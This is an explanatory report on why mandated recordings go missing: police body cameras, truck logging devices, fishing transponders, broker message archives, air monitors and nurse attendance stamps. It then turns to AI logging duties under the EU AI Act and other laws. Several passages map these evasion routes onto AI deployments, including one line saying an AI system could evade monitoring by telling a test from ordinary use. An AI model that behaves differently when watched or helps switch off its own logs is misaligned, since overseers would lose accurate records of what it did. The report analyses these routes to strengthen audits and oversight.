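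Researchers have had little success in predicting which officers will record. The study of 149 officers found only limited links with demographics, assignments or performance. In Phoenix, women recorded 59 per cent of incidents and men about 70 per cent, a difference that surprised Katz. Officers there who had volunteered for a camera used it no more than those ordered to wear one. Rates also varied by precinct, so colleagues and supervisors may influence whether officers record. If a department records 50 per cent of incidents on average, every officer may be recording half the time, or half the officers may always record while the rest never do. Training everyone would make sense in the first case but would not address the problem in the second.

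### Forgetting, equipment failure, unclear rules and choice

Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* lists three possible reasons for a missing recording: the officer forgot, chose not to record, or had no time. Equipment failure and unclear rules can also cause missing recordings.

Departments and auditors mostly cite forgetting and inexperience as reasons for missing recordings. After the audit of the 24th District, the Citizens Police Oversight Commission attributed many of the lapses to possible shortcomings in training, inexperience or stress. Joseph Giacalone, a retired New York police sergeant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that officers often arrive at chaotic scenes and that switching on a camera is "just not a natural thing". A police spokesman cited the heavy workload in the 22nd District but said it did not excuse officers from the rules. In Atlanta, Erika Shields, the police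 chief in 2018, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the department was asking officers for a "culture shift".

Anaheim's rise from 3 to 54 per cent would be expected if officers were learning a new habit. The study of 149 officers fits this explanation less well, because some officers recorded less over time and others improved and then slipped back. Inexperience also seems a weak explanation in Philadelphia's 22nd District, where the city's first camera pilot began in 2014, although individual officers there may be new. When the commission published the audit, it was still trying to find out why officers had not recorded those incidents.

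The camera's event log should make equipment failure the easiest cause to identify, but the Philadelphia auditors' published checklist has no question about batteries or malfunctions. It does include one about whether officers started recording from standby. In the two districts, 12 and 13 per cent of the videos began with the camera switched off completely, so there was no buffered footage to save. Some failures also result from an earlier lapse. Atlanta's auditors warned that a camera stops recording when its memory is full, which can happen if an officer does not upload videos regularly.

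Some officers may not know that a rule applies. Atlanta's 2018 policy required officers to record calls for service but did not specify whether every officer at an incident had to record. For other encounters, it partly let the officer or a supervisor decide whether recording was necessary. The 2025 audit still found the rules unclear for follow-up work and special units. A federal watchdog recently found gaps in the guidance for American immigration officers too, as Figueroa (2026) reported in *ICE resists automatic activation of body cameras despite oversight concerns*.

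In the 22nd District, 17 of the 60 unrecorded incidents were security checks or abandoned vehicles. Officers could easily assume that these did not need filming. But the 60 also included four reports of a person with a weapon and two of a person screaming, and a misunderstanding of the rules seems unlikely to explain those. The auditors recommended training on which incidents officers must record.

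Vague or harsh rules may encourage officers to avoid recording. In *Officer Discretion and the Choice to Record*, Newell and Greidanus (2018) found that officers in two Washington state police departments worried about rules that were too broad, too punitive or ambiguous. They also cite a study by Young and Ready in which recording declined under a policy that let officers decide when to record, particularly among those who had not volunteered for a camera. Recording was also less common when victims were present, which could reflect concern for their privacy.

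Deliberate avoidance is the hardest cause to prove. An early stop is more suspicious than a missing start because the officer has to act to end the recording, which on the cameras Atlanta used in 2018 meant pressing and holding the button. But the officer may have thought the call was over. The Atlanta auditors wrote in 2025 that late starts and early stops could "either be a mistake or an intentional effort to hide wrongdoing" (Bunch, in *Atlanta police are better at using body cameras*).

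In Suffolk County, the two sides disagree about why recordings are missing. Civello said that officers sometimes have to switch their cameras off and that technical problems prevent recording in other cases. Frederick Brewington, a civil rights lawyer, told O'Keeffe that the department would have fixed technical glitches by now, and blamed a lack of accountability. Suffolk's police commissioner, Kevin Catalina, said officers now have to hold down the mute button for as long as they want silence, so they cannot forget to turn the sound back on. This may help settle part of the argument, because forgetfulness will no longer be a plausible excuse if silent recordings remain common.

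Most published audits can establish little more than that a video is missing. To learn why, someone would have to check the camera's log, ask the officer for a reason at the time, and see whether the same officer tends to be missing videos of particular kinds of encounter.

### How a 91 per cent recording rate can hide missing force incidents

Selective deactivation means that recordings are missing more often for the events they were meant to capture than for routine ones. This pattern can be almost invisible in an overall recording rate.

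Suppose a police department's officers must record 10,000 encounters, 200 of which involve force. They record 92 per cent of the routine encounters but only half of the force incidents. These numbers are invented because none of the audits above gives a separate recording rate for force incidents.

| | Encounters | Recorded | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,800 | 9,016 (92%) | 784 |
| Force | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 |
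| All | 10,000 | 9,116 (91%) | 884 |

The department can truthfully report a recording rate of 91 per cent, higher than any in the audits above. If officers had recorded force as reliably as everything else, the rate would have been only one percentage point higher, at 92 per cent, but 16 force incidents would have gone unrecorded instead of 100.

An auditor who draws 125 encounters at random, as many as the reports reviewed in the 22nd District, should expect about 11 missing recordings. But the sample would contain only 2.5 force incidents on average, and about 8 per cent of such samples would contain none. If the sample contained two force incidents and one had no video, the auditor could conclude very little, because at least one of two recordings would be missing about 15 per cent of the time even if officers recorded force at the routine rate of 92 per cent. The auditor would have to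 draw about 2,500 encounters at random to get 50 force incidents.

Many real audits are smaller. For Salt Lake City's *Audits of Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025), staff randomly chose five cases for August. At that rate, an auditor in the imaginary department would come across about one force incident a year.

Sampling videos is worse still, because the sample cannot include the 100 unrecorded force incidents. In Atlanta's first audit, officers had labelled only 1,480 of 491,753 videos, or 0.3 per cent, as showing force, so a random sample of 150 would be expected to contain fewer than one such video. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the auditors found a video in their sample that should have had the label but lacked it.

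It is better to sample force incidents separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. The auditor could check 50 force incidents and 75 routine encounters, for the same total of 125. About 25 of the 50 force incidents would have no video, compared with four if officers recorded force as reliably as routine work. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor would weight the two results by each group's share of all encounters, 2 and 98 per cent. The department had only 200 force incidents, so it might be simpler to check them all.

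The list of force incidents must not depend on the cameras, and ideally it should not depend only on officers' reports. An officer who leaves the camera off may also leave the force out of the written report, so the incident would appear in neither. Complaints, injury records and arrests for resisting an officer can reveal some of these cases. Suffolk's complaint figures are therefore useful, although they cannot give a rate for the whole department.

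Stratified sampling would show that recordings of force are missing, but not why. Half of them could be missing because officers wanted to hide what they did, or because officers under attack had no time to press a button. An auditor could compare these incidents with other sudden emergencies in which officers used no force. If officers recorded most of those, lack of time would be a less convincing explanation.

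A bank might make 10,000 loan decisions, of which applicants later dispute 200. If it logged 92 per cent of the undisputed decisions but only half of the disputed ones, it could also report that its log was 91 per cent complete. A random check of 125 decisions would include only two or three disputed ones, so the bank's supervisor should instead take the disputed decisions from the bank's complaints file and look for each of them in the log.

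## How other compulsory recorders have been evaded

People outside the police also have to record their own conduct. American truck drivers must log their driving time on a device connected to the engine, and many fishing boats carry a transponder that broadcasts their position. American brokers have to archive their business messages, and counties have to measure the pollution in their air. In the Indian district of Udaipur, nurses once had to stamp a register three times a day to prove they were at work. Some people evaded each of these recorders, using five different methods in all.

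| Recorder | Route of evasion | Who held the switch | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging device in trucks | Falsifying the record | The device's supplier | Signs such as impossible speeds in the log |
| Transponder on fishing boats | Switching off | The crew | Gaps in the signal with no technical cause |
| Archive of brokers' messages | Moving to an unrecorded channel | Staff, including senior managers | Messages on staff members' own phones |
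| Air monitors that run on known days | Behaving well only when watched | Local governments and perhaps polluters | Satellite readings from the other days |
| Attendance stamps for nurses | Winning exemptions from above | Health officials | Unannounced visits |

Researchers and regulators tend to publish the cases in which they caught somebody, so this list can't be used to estimate how often compulsory recorders fail. In two of the five cases, monitoring also changed behaviour considerably, at least for a time.

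### Truck drivers kept to their hours and drove faster

Since 18 December 2017, nearly all semi-trucks in the United States have had to carry an electronic logging device (ELD). It replaced the paper logbook, which was easier to falsify, as a way to enforce limits on drivers' working hours. The government expected ELDs to reduce fatigue and so prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested this with data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared small carriers, which mostly waited for the deadline, with eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier. Changes that affect the whole industry should appear in both groups, so a change among small carriers alone is evidence of the mandate's effect.

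Carriers with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer hours violations after the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Material Handling & Logistics' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports the researchers' early finding that the most serious violations fell by about 36 per cent soon after the mandate, and by more than 50 per cent once the regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), enforced it strictly. Small carriers still broke the hours rules more often than the eight large carriers they were compared with.

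Crashes among small carriers did not fall, and The Trucker reports that they rose relative to large carriers. Single-truck carriers also had 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Drivers earn more by covering more miles, and the device now capped the hours they could drive. Balthrop's explanation, in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Truck crashes increase after ELD mandate, study finds*, is that more drivers tried to fit their routes into the time allowed.

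Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, a criminology term for committing less of a monitored offence and more of an unmonitored one. Strictly speaking, the drivers who sped up had not evaded the mandate, since it covered hours, not speed.

The evidence on crashes is weaker than the evidence on hours. The data end eight and a half months after the mandate began, and the comparison is valid only if nothing else changed for small carriers alone during that time.

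### False logs from registered devices

Inspectors check a driver's hours by reading the log, so they would find fewer violations if the device let someone alter it. On 12 November 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) removed 133 devices from its list of registered electronic logging devices (ELDs), the most it has ever removed at once. It revoked 121, and their suppliers withdrew the other 12 (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*).

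According to the agency, some suppliers ran a support line that erased driving time and added false rest periods while the truck was on the road. Others allegedly uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, because a supplier had reduced the driving time but could not change the distance. For example, a driver who covers 520 miles in eight hours averages 65 miles an hour. If the log records only four of those hours, the average becomes 130, and an inspector who knows the distance can see that the log is false.

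The 2018 findings may still hold despite these allegations. Drivers who could erase hours at will would have had little reason to hurry, so the rise in speeding suggests that the device constrained many of them.

The suppliers could do this partly because manufacturers certify their own devices. FMCSA tightened its vetting in December 2025 but did not require outside certification, according to *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025). The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, now wants that requirement. FMCSA had already revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80 per cent more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*. The increase could be due to more fraud or closer scrutiny, and the count does not show how many false logs remain.

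An outside body can also come under the influence of those it monitors. In China, private firms operate cities' air-quality monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines cities that signed other contracts with the firm assigned to run their monitors, and finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time of signing. Officials aged 58 and older, who no longer had a promotion to compete for, did not increase such contracts after a reform. Assignment to a firm was unrelated to a city's economy or pollution, so the cities had not picked a friendly firm. If the contracts did lead to lower pollution readings, the cities influenced the firms after being assigned to them.

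In an AI deployment, the provider or the supplier of the logging software could falsify the record, because its code writes the entries that a bank, for example, later gives its supervisor.

### Fishing boats that go silent

The automatic identification system (AIS) is a transponder that broadcasts a vessel's position to help prevent collisions. Satellites also pick up the signal, and researchers use it to see where fleets fish. The duty to transmit is looser than the duties for the other recorders in this section. Depending on their region, flag and size, some vessels do not need AIS, and others may lawfully turn it off.

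Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, searched 3.7 billion messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019 for suspicious gaps. Poor satellite reception and other technical problems also cause gaps, so the researchers wrote rules to identify those that were probably deliberate. More than 50 nautical miles from shore, they found 55,368 suspected switch-offs by over 40 per cent of the vessels there. The gaps hid 6.0 per cent of fishing vessels' activity, or 3.2 per cent if each gap is counted as two weeks at most.

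That share is small, but the gaps look like selective deactivation, because they fall more often in places where regulators most need the record.

Across all boats, the best predictor of a switch-off was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships loitering nearby. Fishing boats transfer their catch to such ships at sea, which is often legal but can also bring illegal fish to market. Switch-offs also peaked around 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive economic zones end. Many good fishing grounds lie there too, but Welch and colleagues found that switch-offs next to the zones of Argentina, Russia and Peru were more common than the amount of fishing alone would explain. The Oyang 77 stopped transmitting nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with fishing illegally inside.

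Other crews probably had lawful reasons. Tuna boats often stopped transmitting in pirate waters near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea, and trawlers did so in rich fishing grounds that they may have wanted to hide from competitors. The researchers inferred these motives from the boats' locations, so they cannot say which of the 55,368 gaps concealed a crime.

One of the study's hot spots suggests a remedy, though the study did not test any. US trawlers off Alaska also disappear from AIS, but the government requires them to carry a second tracker, which they cannot legally disable and whose signal competitors cannot receive. US authorities can therefore still see where the trawlers are, while their fishing grounds stay secret from competitors. A second tracker would help less off Argentina, where the boats are foreign and their governments seldom share tracking data. Crews sometimes overlook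 a second recorder. One crew turned off their boat's transponder but left another broadcasting from the fishing gear, which exposed a transfer of catch to a cargo ship.

Public bodies seem to have switched off recorders as well. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tests whether American air monitors stop recording on days when local governments forecast bad air. The researchers began with a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that had aroused suspicion during a notorious traffic jam in 2013. Its sampling rate was 33 per cent lower on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. They could detect this pattern because local officials had announced in advance which days they expected to be bad.

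The deployer of an AI system is in much the same position as the crew or the local government, because its engineers can often turn off logging for one task and turn it back on afterwards.

### Business on private phones

US brokers must keep their business communications for at least three years, so firms archive email and messages on company systems. Staff can evade the archive without turning it off by communicating outside those systems.

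In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted that its employees had often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email between 2018 and 2020, and that it had kept none of those messages. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the practice was firm-wide and nobody hid it internally. The managing directors and other supervisors who should have enforced the firm's policy did the same. JPMorgan paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

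The SEC then looked at other firms, and in September 2022 it announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 of them. The second regulator imposed a further $710 million the same day. The firms had gathered messages from the personal phones of a sample of bankers and traders, and the SEC found unrecorded business conversations at all 16, at every level from junior staff to senior executives.

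Checking the archive alone would not have revealed this, just as reviewing uploaded police videos cannot reveal an encounter that was never filmed. When JPMorgan answered subpoenas it received during those years, it often did not search employees' own devices, so investigators in unrelated cases went without evidence, in some instances permanently.

Many of these bankers may have used WhatsApp simply because their clients did, but the record is as incomplete as if they had meant to hide something. The firms already banned private messaging, so a ban was evidently not enough. In the 2022 settlements, they agreed to hire consultants to review how they retain messages from personal devices and how they deal with staff who break the rules. The size of the fines does not show how much business has since moved back to company systems.

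The deployer's own staff could take this route by doing their work through a personal AI account.

### Cleaner air on the days that count

Monitors for particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust, usually collect them on a filter that someone has to take to a laboratory. Running a monitor every day costs about $41,000 a year, according to a 1993 estimate, compared with $21,000 for running it every sixth day. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore lets many sites sample every sixth day, and it publishes the dates before the year begins.

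*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that were monitored only one day in six. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. It did not differ significantly among the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the monitored day.

Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. Zou also found no gap around sites that sample every day, or around more than 800 monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the days when those sites would have sampled.

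The gap averaged 1.6 per cent, which would rarely change whether a county meets the legal standard. It was more than 7 per cent when particle levels in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and disappeared when the air had been well below the limit. If a 7 per cent gap lasted all year and was the same at ground level, the monitor would understate the true average by about 5.5 per cent. A county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms would record about 14.6 and meet the standard.

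The EPA penalises counties rather than individual factories, which gives local governments a reason to care about the monitored days. When they expect bad air, they can issue a warning that asks people to drive less and save energy. Zou looked at 6,232 warnings and found that local governments were about 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. He estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of them, so warnings can explain little of the gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-products plants. These plants usually run at about 60 per cent of capacity and could move production to another day, though Zou has no direct evidence that they did.

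More frequent sampling appears to help. Where monitors ran every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant, although Zou found a response at the sites far from any daily monitor. Random dates might not solve the problem, because local staff have to know when to collect the samples, and their own governments may be coordinating the response. Zou favours continuous monitors.

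Police in Santa Catarina could seldom be sure whether a colleague would start recording, but American counties knew the monitoring dates a year ahead. An AI system could evade monitoring in the same way as the counties if it can tell a test from ordinary use, and so could a deployer that knows when an auditor will sample its log.

### Nurses with permission to be elsewhere

Village health centres in Udaipur, Rajasthan, India, were supposed to open six days a week, but a survey in 2002–03 found them closed 56 per cent of the time, mostly because the nurse was absent. In 2006 the district's health administration and Seva Mandir, a local charity, tried to change this. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) evaluates their attempt.

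At randomly chosen centres, the charity installed locked, password-protected machines that stamped the time and date. On monitored days, the nurse had to stamp a register in the morning, around midday and at 3 p.m. A nurse who missed more than half of these days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and if she did it again the next month the government would suspend her. To measure the effect, field officers made unannounced visits to centres with and without the machines and took dated photographs.

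At centres with one nurse, monitoring covered Mondays only. From May to October 2006, visitors found the nurse present on 59 per cent of Mondays at monitored centres and 30 per cent at the others. The size of this gain is uncertain because the comparison centres received few early visits. A firmer estimate, covering all days of the week, is a gain of 24 percentage points, with a standard error of 9. Nurses were also present more often on unmonitored days, the opposite of what happened with speeding truck drivers.

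The gain did not last. Between November 2006 and June 2007, attendance on Mondays was 43 per cent in both groups, and by July 2007 the monitored nurses were present less often than the others. At centres with two nurses, where the machines monitored one three days a week, that nurse's attendance fell from over 60 per cent to about 30 per cent.

Officially recorded absences did not increase, though. As the number of stamped days fell, "exempt days" and days with "machine problems" replaced them, so very few nurses lost any pay. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until she received a new one, and the charity found it increasingly hard to reach nurses who had reported a fault.

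Nurses could not grant themselves exempt days. A nurse could be excused for a meeting or for work in the villages, but her supervisors, who also handled her pay, were supposed to verify the reason. Banerjee and colleagues found that the number of official meetings had not risen, but fieldwork such as surveys and immunisation, which nobody could check, had increased. The officials would not share their list of exemptions. They were either granting excuses they knew to be false or letting nurses invent them. During this time, the charity was sending the district's chief medical officer graphs of the increase.

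Banerjee and colleagues suggest that health officials used exemptions to weaken the scheme because they had to face the nurses' complaints. They could hardly refuse the scheme, since the head of the district had wanted it, and cancelling it openly would have been embarrassing when it only required nurses to turn up half the time. Granting enough exemptions kept it in force on paper without anyone breaking a rule.

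In September 2007, after the period these results cover, the charity began requiring nurses to bring in a broken machine and collect it within three days. That might stop the breakages but does nothing about exemptions. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that supervisors quickly undermine such schemes if they have any discretion over how the incentives apply.

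American truckers have a milder and open exemption. The electronic logging device (ELD) mandate does not cover trucks from before 2000, as the U.S. Department of Transportation recently affirmed. Scott and colleagues wondered whether some firms keep old trucks running to avoid the device, but lacked the evidence to tell. A regulator could similarly exempt a whole class of AI systems from monitoring, and a deployer's senior managers could exempt individual cases if the rules let them decide what counts as an exception.

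Seva Mandir had better results in its own schools, where 40 per cent of teachers had been absent. Absence fell by half when it monitored attendance and linked incentives to it. The charity ran those schools and wanted the teachers in class. In the health centres, it could only collect the stamps and pass them to officials who preferred not to act on them.

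## What the law requires AI systems to log

The European Union's AI Act, the main law on AI logs, requires some AI systems to be able to keep a log. For most of these systems, it lets the provider decide what to record.

The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or police work. Others are part of products covered by Annex I that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. A general chatbot or coding agent usually belongs to neither group, so the Act does not require anyone to log what it does, however capable it is.

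### What the log is for

Article 12, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The log has to serve three purposes:

1. It must help to identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it.
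2. It must help the provider to follow how the system performs after sale, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.
3. It must let the deployer monitor the system in use.

All three concern the system's general performance, and none covers explaining a single decision to the person it affected. A provider might decide that monthly counts of refusals are enough to detect discrimination, and not log messages between agents, such as the one about the employer's name in the loan example. A regulator could object that Article 12 also requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, but could not point to a list of required entries. The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, also notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

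The exception is remote biometric identification, recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a street camera with a watchlist. For these systems, the European Commission's *Article 12* requires the log to show at least when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input data behind each match, and who verified the result. Normally at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

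Even this list omits a good deal. If 10,000 people walk past a camera and the system reports three matches, the log must contain the images behind those three but need not contain anything about the other 9,997 people. Leaving them out protects passers-by, but an auditor who wants to know how often the system missed someone on the watchlist would then have no images to check. The log also does not have to show how many faces the system searched.

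Article 26(10) also requires police who run such a search on existing footage to document each use in the police file and report their use to the authorities every year, though they may withhold sensitive operational data. They generally need authorisation from a judge or another independent authority. If authorisation is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

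### A system that can log may not be logging

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, read alone, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that can keep logs, but it does not require anyone to keep the log running. A system with logging switched off still technically allows for recording, as a body-worn camera does in standby.

Other parts of the Act point to a stricter reading. Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs that a system has "automatically generated", and a duty to keep logs for months would serve little purpose if the deployer could avoid it by never generating any. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must describe, "where relevant", how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A deployer who turns off logging that the instructions require therefore breaks the Act.

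The stricter reading seems better, but under it much depends on the provider's instructions. If a provider ships its product with tool-call logging turned off and describes it as optional, a deployer who leaves the setting alone has followed the instructions. The instructions therefore work much like a police department's activation policy, except that the company writing them is trying to sell the product and may not want to burden customers with storage costs. Nobody has tested either reading in an enforcement case, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

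### Who has to keep the log

Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Both apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The plain-language summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page omits this condition and says only that deployers must keep logs for at least six months. The full text appears below the summary, and the page states that its summaries are not legally binding.

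The Act does not define control, so who controls the log depends on how the companies have set up the system. If the loan software runs on the bank's own servers, the bank presumably controls the log. If the provider hosts the software and gives the bank only a screen of results, the provider does. If the provider hosts it but the bank can download the log at any time, both probably have a duty to keep it. The hardest case involves a third company, such as the developer of the language model inside the product. That company may store the only detailed copy of what the model received and wrote, or may have agreed to store nothing.

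Article 25(4) requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could cover logs, but the article does not mention them. No article expressly requires either company to take control of the log. If nobody could obtain a log from the product, the provider would have trouble showing that it meets Article 12. The provider would have less trouble if a basic log were available and only the detailed one could not be obtained.

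Under Article 21, an authority that makes a reasoned request can obtain the logs from the provider, again only if they are under the provider's control. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities, but the authority may first have to work out which company to approach.

Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs. The period has to be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which may mean longer, although other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can make it shorter. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. An investigator in the fifth year could therefore have a detailed description of the system's design but no record of what it did in a given case.

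Under a slightly different rule, banks must keep the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires. The sentence that creates this duty sets no retention period of its own.

### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26. Guides written before the change give the old dates, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows the new ones.

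| High-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone (Annex III), such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| In a regulated product (Annex I, Section A), such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| In machinery | Through separate rules, due by 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already on the market and meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

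The exemption in the fourth row may matter more than the delay. According to the amending regulation's preamble, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The exemption also covers the system's deployers, and it has no end date for private customers.

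How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change in design. Software companies update their products often, and replacing the underlying language model looks like a significant change. A provider that wanted to keep the exemption would have a reason to describe each update as minor.

The Commission may also limit the logging requirements for regulated products where the law on those products gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, and the overall level of protection must not fall.

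Article 12 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect Article 12, on logging capability, and Article 19, on the provider's logs. The requirements don't have to reflect Article 26, which sets duties for organizations that use AI systems. A company that builds an AI-controlled industrial robot should therefore face a logging duty, but the factory that uses the robot may not.

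### General-purpose models in the meantime

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind most chatbots, have separate duties that the amendments did not postpone, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and track, document and report serious incidents.

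A developer can hardly track incidents without keeping some records of use. But these duties do not require a general log of the model's inputs and outputs, and they set no minimum period for keeping one.

The amendments do now let the Commission's AI Office order a company that provides an AI system built on its own model to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. The power does not cover several kinds of system, including those in regulated products and some that financial institutions provide. Like an order to preserve police footage after a complaint, it can stop a company from deleting a log only if the log was made in the first place.

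### The unfinished standards

Engineers will look to technical standards for the missing detail. A provider that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers, once the Commission has accepted the standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. This gives the people who write a logging standard considerable influence over what companies record.

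*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as an international standard on how to log AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 as the European standard that builds on it and links it to the Act.

Neither document could give a provider the presumption of conformity when Smith was writing in June 2026. National standards bodies had voted on a draft of the international text between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and by June it was a final draft. The project page for German standards body DIN's *Artificial intelligence* already numbers it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but lists the European version as a draft. The second document went out for comment in May 2026. A standard on quality management is further along. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published that standard's reference,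 according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. Its section on events to log follows the purposes in Article 12, and according to its introduction, the draft sets requirements for determining exactly which events a system logs. The provider would have to follow a method when choosing the events and would have to reassess the choice over time. Two providers of similar hiring systems could still end up with different logs.

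VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German engineering association, summarises the international draft as it stood in December 2025. Routine operation, automated checks and human interventions all trigger logging. The entries include error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times and, where privacy permits, user identities. Much more of the summary concerns technical faults than bad decisions. A log of errors would have contained nothing about the loan case, because the agent compared the two names correctly and the system then drew a poor conclusion from the difference.

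The draft also lets each organisation's governance scheme determine who can read, write or delete logs, and it prescribes no format. An investigator who has to match two companies' logs may find that the logs have little in common.

Time pressure could let weaknesses into the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the comment round is positive. The committee then addresses the comments only in the next version, so if the logging standard takes this route, a gap that reviewers noticed in 2026 could remain in the first published edition. Openness is also a problem. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent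 (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### China and the United States

China had already set the same six-month minimum for keeping logs in its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017. The law requires network operators, including companies that offer AI services online, to record how their networks run and any security incidents. But a network log may show that a user connected at 10:15 and not what the system answered.

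The country's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, normally require providers to put a visible label on AI-generated content. Providers may leave the label off at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling, but they must then keep a log of who received the content, again for at least six months.

The United States has no general federal AI law, but older record-keeping rules apply whether a person or a machine does the work, and some require records to be kept longer than the AI Act does. Regulation B, the federal rule on equal access to credit, requires lenders to keep a consumer's application and the recorded information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. In the loan example, that would probably include the payslips and the credit bureau's reply. The three-year rule that JPMorgan broke would also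 cover a message to a client that an AI system wrote. Neither rule requires a firm to make its AI system record the steps it took to reach the decision or write the message.

State AI laws tend to require documents about a system rather than a record of its operation. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as first passed, required deployers of high-risk systems to keep impact assessments and related records for at least three years. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. In Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senator Ron Wyden reintroduced in 2025, would require companies to assess automated decision systems and keep the assessments.

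California's employment rules come closer to requiring logs. Since October 2025, employers there have had to keep automated-decision data for four years, including data that a hiring system used or produced. That period is far longer than the EU minimum, but the rules do not require the system to generate a log.

### Cars that will not drive themselves without a recorder

Cars also fall outside Article 12, because the AI Act leaves them to vehicle law. The recording rules there are much more definite.

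Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has had to carry an event data recorder, which stores details such as speed and braking from just before, during and just after a collision. Under the 2019 law that introduced this rule, the recorder must be impossible to deactivate. American rules do not require manufacturers to fit a recorder, but they specify what it must capture if a car has one.

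UN Regulation No. 157 requires a recorder in cars that can steer and brake by themselves on motorways. The recorder logs, with a time stamp, each time the automated system switches on or off, each request for the driver to take over, and events such as emergency manoeuvres, serious failures and detected collisions. The driver has no button to stop the recording. The automated system may start only if the recorder is working, so the driver has to drive manually if it breaks.

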